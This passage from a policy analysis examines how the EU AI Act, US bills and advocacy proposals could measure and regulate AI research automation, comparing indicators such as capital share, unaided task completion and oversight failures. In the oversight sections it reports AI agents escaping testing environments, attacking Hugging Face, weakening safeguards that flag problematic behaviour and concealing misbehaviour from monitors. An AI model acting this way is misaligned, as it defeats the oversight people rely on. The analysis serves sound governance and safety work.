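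In its guidelines, the Commission interprets placing a model on the market more broadly, to include using it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Using a model to design and train the company's next commercial model could well count as essential. However, the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

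artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* contains a second argument for coverage. It exempts models used for purely internal, non-essential processes, but then adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject" to the relevant obligations. The most natural reading is that the exemption for internal use does not apply to these models. Whether "always" also removes the need to place the model on the market is much less clear, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

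Pistillo, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, finds a third argument more persuasive. An automated researcher combines a model with software that lets it run code, read the company's files and start experiments. The Act calls this combination an AI system, and its rules for systems cover those a provider supplies for its "own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.

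This argument also seems not to apply if a company's staff use the system only in California, because that does not seem to count as using it in the EU. Pistillo notes that the Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, such as research results that the company shares with its European office. But that provision refers to systems, not models, and a company could avoid it by not sharing the results with its European staff.

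A separate exemption covers models and systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo argues that this exemption is narrow because another recital distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific, while applying AI to make better use of a company's chips would be product-oriented.

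Pistillo also gives reasons to doubt the analogy. Scientific research can be done on a huge scale, as the Large Hadron Collider shows, and EU data protection law defines it broadly, including privately funded applied research. A new training method might be both a scientific discovery and the basis of next year's product. Still, a general-purpose model that a company also uses for ordinary coding would fail the "sole purpose" test. The exemption would be more useful to a company that built a dedicated research model and kept it separate from its other work.

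The case for covering an internal model seems fairly strong if employees in the EU use it to develop products for the EU market. It is weak if the model never leaves a laboratory outside the EU. A company that intends to release a model later has less room to avoid the rules, because the Code of Practice requires its signatories to manage risks throughout the model's life, including before release. But a company could keep its best research model in-house permanently, or delay deciding whether to release it.

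### Would the regime notice automated research?

Even if the Act covers an internal model, the Commission may not find out about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined the EU rules and several American laws and bills and found three recurring gaps, including the uncertainty about scope and regulators' inability to determine independently which internal systems exist or what they can do. An internal model also lacks the outside users, journalists and researchers who might notice problems with a released one.

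The two-week notification should help, since it obliges the company to come forward. But a company that believes its internal model falls outside the Act will not notify the Commission, and the Commission would need information about the model to prove the company wrong. The Code of Practice also requires a detailed report on a model's capabilities only when a company places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. This would address the gap more directly.

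The remaining gap concerns systems that keep changing. A company may retrain an internal model every day, give it new tools and connect it to other models. The Code requires the company to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have materially undermined its earlier case for the model's safety. The company makes that judgment itself, so it could decide that each change was minor even if the changes together turned a coding assistant into something close to an independent researcher. The Code also lets companies define their own acceptable level of risk.

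The Code lists the capability to automate AI research and development among the sources of systemic risk, and it requires model reports to describe how the company uses the model to develop or evaluate other models. The Annex XIII criterion on autonomy and access to tools is also relevant. The annex's two criteria on users help little, because an internal model can transform a company's research without having any registered customers.

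The regime does not measure how much of its research a company has automated. The Act classifies models, whereas research automation depends on what a company does with them, how many copies it runs and how much of the work it delegates to them. Suppose two companies each train a model with 10²⁶ operations and sell it in the EU. One uses AI for 5% of its research tasks and the other for 95%. The presumption applies equally to both models, and it would have applied just as early if neither company had automated any research.

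## What could be measured to trigger duties on AI research automation

A trigger that could tell those two companies apart would need an indicator of how research gets done, or of what automating it leads to. Chan and colleagues propose 14 such indicators in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from monitoring daily work and four from company records. The metrics are mainly meant to inform companies and governments, and the paper recommends reading several together because none tracks automation perfectly.

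A rough number can still inform people, but companies will contest one that activates legal duties. An indicator for a law should pass four tests:

- *Common definition.* Two auditors with the same records would arrive at the same figure.
- *Comparable across firms.* A higher figure means more automation, not a different way of counting.
- *Known baseline.* Regulators know what the figure used to be and how much it normally moves.
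- *Shown link to harm.* Evidence connects high readings with danger, as past banking crises do for the credit-to-GDP gap.

### Tasks that AI finishes unaided

The most direct indicator is the share of research work that AI completes without help:

*A* = Σ *h*ᵢ*u*ᵢ / Σ *h*ᵢ

Here *h*ᵢ is the number of hours task *i* would take a person, and *u*ᵢ is 1 if AI finished the task alone and 0 if it didn't. Weighting by hours matters a great deal. If AI does 100 one-hour tasks in a week while people do five 40-hour projects, AI has done 95% of the tasks but only a third of the hours of work.

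Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes exactly this number. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on work that staff chose to delegate. If they delegated a fifth of all their work, *A* would be about 9%. Anthropic's index covers all of its AI research and development and weights tasks by human working time. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude also generated some of the ratings behind the index.

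The word "unaided" is just as ambiguous. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. For those tasks, counting every success would therefore more than double the figure for unaided successes.

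A change in the mix of tasks can also change the average. At OpenAI's rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code to serve models, a company that delegated equal amounts of each would have an overall rate of 52%. If monitoring rose to four-fifths of the delegated work, the overall rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

A regulator could prevent this by holding the mix of work constant, as statisticians do when they track the price of a fixed basket of goods. It could base the mix on a taxonomy from the research organization Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. OpenAI already uses this taxonomy to sort its agents' work. Someone would still have to choose the weight of each category and revise the weights as the work changed.

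Even when the automated share of research, *A*, is measured well, research speed does not rise in proportion to it. If research steps must follow one another and AI does its part instantly, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *A*). Automating half of the work doubles the speed, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 95% by 20. Real research would gain less, because experiments take time and computing power. But the model shows why Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human bottleneck could greatly accelerate progress while hardly changing the metrics.

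### Researchers' time

Chan and colleagues suggest using software to sort researchers' screen activity into categories such as writing code, running experiments, prompting AI and reviewing its output. A large shift from doing research to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation. The company would hold the records, and staff might reasonably object to the surveillance.

These records would also show how much attention people give to what AI produces. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI reported an average of 5.7 per researcher in October, though the two figures may not use exactly the same denominator. A researcher who spent one hour a day reviewing agents would have had about 25 hours of agent activity to cover in August and 46 in October. This is only a rough warning sign, since much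 of that activity may need no review.

Time records miss thinking done away from the computer, and they can shift for reasons unrelated to automation. For example, OpenAI's tally of staff contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% from January through September, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A baseline is also hard to establish, because nobody can go back and record how researchers spent their days before coding agents arrived.

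Counting researchers is easier, but it could badly mislead a regulator. Chan and colleagues expect human labor to become more valuable before full automation, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it needs far fewer people.

### Capital share of research spending

Chan and colleagues define the capital share as the computing costs of research divided by all research spending, including labor and other costs. A narrower version isolates what a company spends on AI that does research:

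capital share = AI spending / (AI spending + labor cost)

At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October. OpenAI has not said what a researcher costs, so this calculation assumes $500,000 a year, or $2,000 for each of 250 working days. The capital share, meaning AI's share of the combined cost of AI and labor, is then 2,400 / 4,400, or 55%. The table repeats the calculation for earlier months and for a labor cost twice as high. The March figure comes from Tunguz, an investor who analyzed OpenAI's data.

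| 2026 | AI use per day, median researcher | Capital share if labor costs $2,000 a day | Capital share if labor costs $4,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Mid-August | $600 | 23% | 13% |
| October | $2,400 | 55% | 38% |

The share would have met a 50% threshold in October under one assumption but not the other. The company's accounts could show which assumption is correct. Under either one, the share rose from almost nothing to a large part of the total in about seven months.

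A law would also need to specify which price and which average to use. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and if running the agents costs it a quarter of the list price, October's capital share falls from 55% to 23%. The median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users spend, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. In a team of ten where nine people use $2,400 a day and one uses $23,000, the capital share is 69%. A law should therefore use company totals rather than the median.

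It is harder to decide whether to count all computing costs, as Chan and colleagues do. Suppose the company also spends $10,000 per researcher per day on training runs and experiments. The broad capital share would then have been 83% in March and 86% in October, so it would barely have changed when the agents arrived. The narrow share is more sensitive, but calculating it requires the company to separate AI that does research from other computing. The narrow share also falls when AI gets cheaper. If prices dropped by 90% and the agents did the same work, October's 55% would become 11%.

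Capital share is the easiest of these indicators to audit. Companies record their research spending for budgets and taxes, and tax law already has a standard definition of research. But the indicator's link to harm is weak, because a company can spend heavily on agents that achieve little.

### Experiment efficiency

Agents can run many experiments without learning much from them. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown significantly. A measure of how much AI learns from a given amount of computing would be a better indicator than a count of experiments.

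A controlled comparison could do this. Chan and colleagues propose giving the same research tasks to people, to AI systems and to mixed teams. An evaluator could also record how much computing each group needed to reach the same result, and calculate

experiment efficiency = computing the experts needed / computing the AI needed

If the experts needed $10,000 of computing and a model needed $5,000, the model would be twice as efficient. Some early evidence suggests that AI can help choose experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, Wen and others (2025) showed that AI systems can predict which of two research ideas will do better on benchmarks, sometimes better than human experts can.

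An outside evaluator could run the same test on every company's models, if the companies provided access to unreleased ones. Recruiting experts to set a human baseline is expensive, but Chan and colleagues note that testing AI against an existing baseline adds little cost. The baseline is harder to keep consistent, because people differ in skill and their performance is less reproducible than an AI system's.

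Such a test wouldn't show how much a company relies on AI for its research decisions. Chan and colleagues point out that real research has vaguer goals, longer projects and messier feedback than benchmarks do. The staff OpenAI interviewed still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they were asked about for GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That suggests AI was beginning to contribute research ideas, though interviews are weak evidence of how much.

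### Speed of capability gains

A government might care less about who does the research than about how fast AI improves. One way to measure this is pretraining loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. For a text of *N* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity, a related measure, is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

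In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of this measure for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The models were tested on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code that they had not trained on. Pachocki proposed that companies compare their results and use them to inform shared safety standards, and acknowledged that publication would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

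The independent evaluator METR fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss data, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This ratio is sensitive to the slow early trend. If the loss had fallen by 0.03 a year before February 2026, the same recent decline would be about five times as fast.

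The acceleration may also have little to do with automated research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. This explanation relies partly on guesses about which models share the same pretraining, but it fits the timing of the break, and a regulator would need to rule it out before attributing the acceleration to automation.

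Loss also doesn't capture capability gains made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve but warned that using loss as a limit has drawbacks, including an incentive for companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

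The 2026 data show the opposite discrepancy. OpenAI's perplexity broke from its trend, but two capability indices, ECI and MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the discrepancy arises because models differ in how well they use multiple tokens of output. A law based on loss would have registered a dramatic acceleration, while one based on either index would have registered no break.

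Still, loss has an advantage over the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes someone at METR as saying that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A threshold on training computation would miss that progress. But to compare companies, a regulator would need to test every model on the same secret text and adjust for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. OpenAI's code would be unsuitable because it resembles its own models' training data.

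Scores on capability tests can replace loss, but the baseline problem remains. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. In another LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the trend to allow for a one-time jump with a larger family of models and got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

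Epoch AI found a similar ambiguity in older data. Models that reason through a problem before answering improved roughly two to three times as fast as earlier ones, but several curves fitted each metric well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. One of its four metrics showed no acceleration. A law that activates duties when progress reaches twice its normal speed would therefore have to specify the test, the years that count as normal and the curve to fit.

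### Failures of human oversight

Fast research is more dangerous if people can no longer tell what their AI systems are doing. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Several of their metrics are relevant to this gap, including defects in AI-generated work, the actions AI is allowed to take without approval, and incidents in which AI tries to subvert research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehavior.

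A simple count of incidents would be a poor indicator, because a company that monitors its systems closely finds more of them. Another of the metrics could help correct for this. The company instructs an AI system to misbehave in a controlled test and records how often its monitoring catches it. Then

estimated incidents = incidents found / detection rate

Suppose a company finds 12 incidents in a year when its monitoring catches 60% of test cases, and 18 the next year, when it catches 90%. The count rose by half, but dividing each count by that year's catch rate gives an estimate of 20 incidents in both years. This correction assumes that real misbehavior is as easy to detect as the staged misbehavior in the tests. If an AI system conceals its actions well, the estimate will be too low.

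Companies hold nearly all of this evidence and have reasons not to look for more. EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments. A company that expects a lawsuit for each incident it records will be tempted to define incidents narrowly. Monitoring can also become unreliable. EconoTimes reported that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

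Oversight failures are nevertheless the indicator most closely linked to harm, and they have already prompted a company to act. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its controls.

OpenAI's account of that summer also shows how work can shift to models that a restriction doesn't cover. In August, OpenAI added security rules for its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. A duty that covered only the model involved in an incident could have the same result.

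### No indicator passes every test

| Indicator | Common definition | Comparable across firms | Known baseline | Shown link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished unaided | No, but a shared taxonomy exists | No | Less than a year of data | Indirect |
| Researchers' time | Proposed categories only | Weakly | No | Indirect, through time spent on review |
| Capital share | Nearly, using accounting rules | Yes, with common prices | Recoverable from past accounts | Weak |
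| Experiment efficiency | Yes, for a fixed test | Yes, with access to models | Human experts, whose skill varies | Not shown |
| Speed of capability gains | Yes, for a given test | Only on shared tests | Disputed | Plausible but not shown |
| Failures of oversight | No | No | No | Closest |

The indicators that are easiest to define are the least informative about danger. This makes a single-number trigger unattractive for heavy duties, but it matters less for light ones. For example, a regulator could use capital share to decide which companies have to report. The reports could then cover oversight failures, using definitions that the regulator improves over time.

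Chan and colleagues also caution that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened, and that companies might understate it to avoid intervention. They suggest that independent organizations help corroborate the results. They also want governments to develop confidential reporting, possibly limited to industry-wide totals, because some figures would reveal strategy to competitors. Those totals could inform the public but could not support a designation, which needs evidence about a particular company.

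### Thresholds that companies and researchers have proposed

The leading companies already have thresholds for automated research in their safety frameworks, the policies that link a model's capabilities to safeguards. As Chan and colleagues described them in March 2026, the thresholds measure different things:

- Anthropic's concerns speed. It refers to compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one.
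- OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns assistance. It covers a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.
- Google DeepMind's concerns potential. It recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

METR's estimate of 1.9 is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, and its confidence interval includes 2. But METR compared Anthropic's models with their own historical trend on certain tests, which may not match the pace of AI progress in 2018–2024. OpenAI's threshold is harder to check. Its median researcher's AI use in October, at list prices, cost more than a $500,000 engineer would, but that figure doesn't measure how much the agents helped. Google DeepMind's wording includes "significantly", which leaves most of the decision to the company.

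*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines two thresholds that emerged from a workshop with 20 participants. A company crosses Threshold One when going without AI agents would reduce its productivity in software research more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. This measures how much the company depends on AI, so a company might cross it without doubling its research speed if a shortage of computing power held back its experiments.

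In OpenAI's survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. That is not far below the threshold of half, but it is only a rough guide because the question was hypothetical and concerned each person's own team. Respondents may also have imagined losing their least productive colleagues, in which case 40% overstates what the agents are worth.

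Threshold Two concerns danger more directly. AI agents cross it when they can improve quickly, for example within a year, to capabilities that could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They must be able to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training, and with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues propose no specific metric and accept that AI may never cross this threshold. A regulator would have to rely on forecasts and tests, because waiting to observe such an improvement would mean acting too late.

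Clymer and colleagues call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They want companies to have safeguards in place by the time AI reaches the thresholds, and they estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A law that required those practices only after a company crossed Threshold One would therefore start far too late. A lower threshold might still not give companies enough time, because Anthropic's index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

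## Bills and research proposals that adapt these regimes to AI

Proposals for governing the most advanced AI have multiplied in the United States since 2025, and several would cover automated research. Some explicitly copy a financial or health regime, while others include similar mechanisms without naming a source.

### A duty to report automated research

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would have the Secretary of Commerce designate AI models and their developers. The Secretary would have 180 days to write regulations that set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The bill sets no thresholds itself, but it would require the Secretary to give particular weight to whether a model can do the things that developers have to report.

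A designated developer would have to report certain events within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that they had occurred. These events include a model trying to evade human oversight, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and dangerous cyber or weapons capabilities. The developer would also have to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research, but only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that there could be serious implications for national security or public safety.

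What the clause covers depends on the meaning of "unprompted", which the bill does not define. OpenAI's agents work on tasks that staff give them, and Anthropic's Claude works from broad prompts. A literal reading would exclude both, however much of the research the agents do. It would include a model that started improving AI systems without being asked, which would be alarming but isn't how companies are automating their research. On a looser reading, "unprompted" means only that the model needs no detailed instructions, so much of the agents' current work might count.

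If the word were deleted, a company might have to report every new model, because any good coding assistant speeds up AI research. The developer would then have to decide for itself, using the terms "materially" and "serious implications", which progress is ordinary and which is dangerous. The clause is also based on what a model has been shown to do, not on how much the company relies on it. Anthropic's index of AI-led research rose steeply over six months, and it is hard to say on which day the seven-day period would have started.

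In return for incident reports, the bill would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it. It would also bar federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. This should make companies less tempted to define incidents narrowly for fear of lawsuits, although they would remain liable if someone proved the same facts independently.

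The government could still use a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, but the scope of that exception is unclear. An order to stop using a model for research, for example, would prevent a risk but also regulate the company. The Secretary could impose fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the reporting rules.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no clause on automated research, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a company from using a model for it. The bill applies to any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Heavier duties depend on the company's size over the previous 36 months, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains. (Trahan is a cosponsor.)

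| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model it releases; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
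| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to enter a tier. One that spent $12 billion in three years but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to publish a safety framework. That could easily happen to a company that kept its best models for its own research and had little to sell.

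A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. This is odd because the bill requires the Under Secretary to consider better algorithms, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a quarter, a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take 5 × 10²⁵ and no longer count as a frontier model, although it would be just as capable. Automated research could produce this kind of improvement.

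The emergency powers apply to all three tiers and work in steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that developing, releasing or internally using a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and issues a provisional order. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
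3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The Secretary must lift an order once the company meets the order's conditions or the imminent risk has passed, and must answer a company's request to lift it within 14 days. Restrictions under this bill therefore end unless the government justifies them again, whereas FSOC designations last until two thirds of the members vote to end them.

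At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must give the company all the information behind it. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, which weakens these protections. A federal court can generally review only a final order, so a company might wait 45 days before a judge considers the evidence. The judge would then ask whether the order was arbitrary and capricious, the standard under which MetLife won. MetLife could argue its case before FSOC designated it, but an AI company could lose the use of its best model on the first day.

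These powers would be difficult to use against automated research as such. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, certain unsupervised harmful conduct, or a model evading control. A sudden fivefold increase in the speed of a company's research would not meet this definition unless the Secretary could connect it to such an incident.

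The procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would change current practice. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and how the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions.

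Neither Moran's bill nor the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act cites a financial or health regime as a model. The FRONTIER Act does borrow one definition from public health law. It shields licensed verifiers from most lawsuits, except those for willful misconduct, and uses the definition of that term in the statute that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). They drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley,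 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September 17, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As far as the public record shows, the House has passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor Moran's bill.

### Ten incidents and a health-style alarm

Both bills depend on companies recognizing a reportable incident when one occurs. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested how well criteria for such incidents work. They designed a sequence of eight criteria and ran ten incidents through it. The result for each incident was "escalate" (it needs international coordination), "alert" (sharing information or offering support is enough) or "discard".

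The criteria ask, in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights, or a developer losing control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they belong together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
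7. Did it do permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The third criterion is modeled on the WHO's list of diseases that countries must always report. Meeting it leads directly to escalation, even if nobody has been hurt. The fourth comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires financial firms to count computer failures with the same cause together.

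| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hacking with Claude Code; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian-funded influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
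| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed role for AI; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

These results do not measure accuracy, because there was no independent answer to compare them with. Gomez and colleagues also selected the ten incidents, all of them notable, so the test provides little evidence about how many trivial events the criteria would escalate. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently.

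Two of the results are also hard to reconcile with the framework's rules. Gomez and colleagues escalated the deepfakes and the psychological harm by grouping many small harms together, which they say was enough to meet the severity criterion of level 4 out of 5. Yet they report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm, and that the framework has no way to add up categories. They may have relied on their own judgment, in which case the framework was closer to guided discretion than its flowchart suggests.

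The test was more useful for finding weaknesses in existing rules. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Moran's bill avoids this because it would require developers to report dangerous capabilities before anyone used them, as well as near misses that ended well only by luck. The FRONTIER Act is more exposed to another weakness they describe, assessing each incident separately, because its definition of catastrophic risk counts only deaths and damage from a single incident.

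None of the eight criteria mentions research automation, and none of the ten incidents involved it. Research automation would fit the framework badly because it has no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues call ongoing harms of this kind "standing conditions". Such a condition would set off either a permanent alarm or none at all, depending on whether it meets the criteria.

Gomez and colleagues take their solution from finance. Banks expect some fraud, so they watch for abnormal changes and escalate only when losses exceed a tolerance. A regulator could treat research automation the same way and react when it grew much faster than before. But setting a tolerance requires agreed categories and a record of normal values, and Gomez and colleagues concede that such baselines will take sustained data collection.

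### Quarterly filings and if-then plans

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, has proposed a federal law that would require AI developers to report every quarter on how far they have automated their research, and to report any material change within four business days of discovering it. ARI's blueprint for the law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

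ARI says it adapted this from the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which require listed companies to file quarterly reports and disclose major events promptly. Other parts of the blueprint also come from finance. A standing government team would examine each developer, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks, and regulators would oversee private verifiers, as a federal board oversees the auditors of public companies.

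The filings would rely mainly on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power a company devotes to autonomous work in each category of research. The company's own estimates, such as how many researchers its agents replace, would only supplement these figures. Each filing would also describe human review, including the share of the agents' outputs that people examine, because measuring automation alone can miss differences in risk. If two companies each devote 40% of their research computing to autonomous work, but staff examine half of the outputs at one and 2% at the other, the second is probably more dangerous.

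A quarterly schedule seems reasonable for now. During the six-month rise in Anthropic's index, a regulator would have received about two regular filings, plus any notices of material change. ARI leaves the measurement rules to regulators, who would have to decide what makes a change material. If they left that decision to the companies, the four-day notice requirement would be no clearer than the word "unprompted".

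The filings could lead to an examination, stricter reporting or tougher standards in the next review, but no number in them would automatically restrict a company's research. The government would keep the filings confidential, apart from public summaries on safety and oversight. Under ARI's proposal, regulators could not penalize a company for a truthful disclosure alone.

For sudden dangers, ARI proposes a separate emergency power. Senior officials could immediately halt development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A company would therefore reach a judge within days, compared with up to 45 days under the FRONTIER Act. The government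 would have less time to prepare its evidence, which could be a problem if the danger lay inside a company's own systems, which only the company understood.

IFP proposes thresholds with fewer legal consequences. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to write guidelines that include "if-then" commitments. If automated research crossed a threshold of unacceptable risk, the government and companies would consider moving staff and computing power to safety research, society's defenses, or spreading existing AI.

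This is less drastic than a pause, since companies would keep their resources and might still improve their models faster than they do today. IFP does not think automation currently justifies such a shift, and it is not asking anyone to commit to a particular set of rules. It sees the main value in planning for "the day after" an explosion in capabilities. The thresholds do not have values yet, and crossing one would start a discussion without requiring anyone to act. CAISI would also need more capacity, for which IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year.

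ARI has published a blueprint for a law, without statutory text, and IFP's guidelines are a recommendation to an agency. Congress would have to turn the blueprint into a bill before it could bind anyone.

### Regulate the model or the company?

The FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint both use training compute to help decide whom to cover. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for basing that decision on the company instead. Its sample statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

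Critics of compute thresholds mainly argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which performed better the longer it reasoned about a question, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that could beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. o1-mini would almost certainly have been below a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Many copies of a small model working together could also be dangerous, even if that model is below the threshold.

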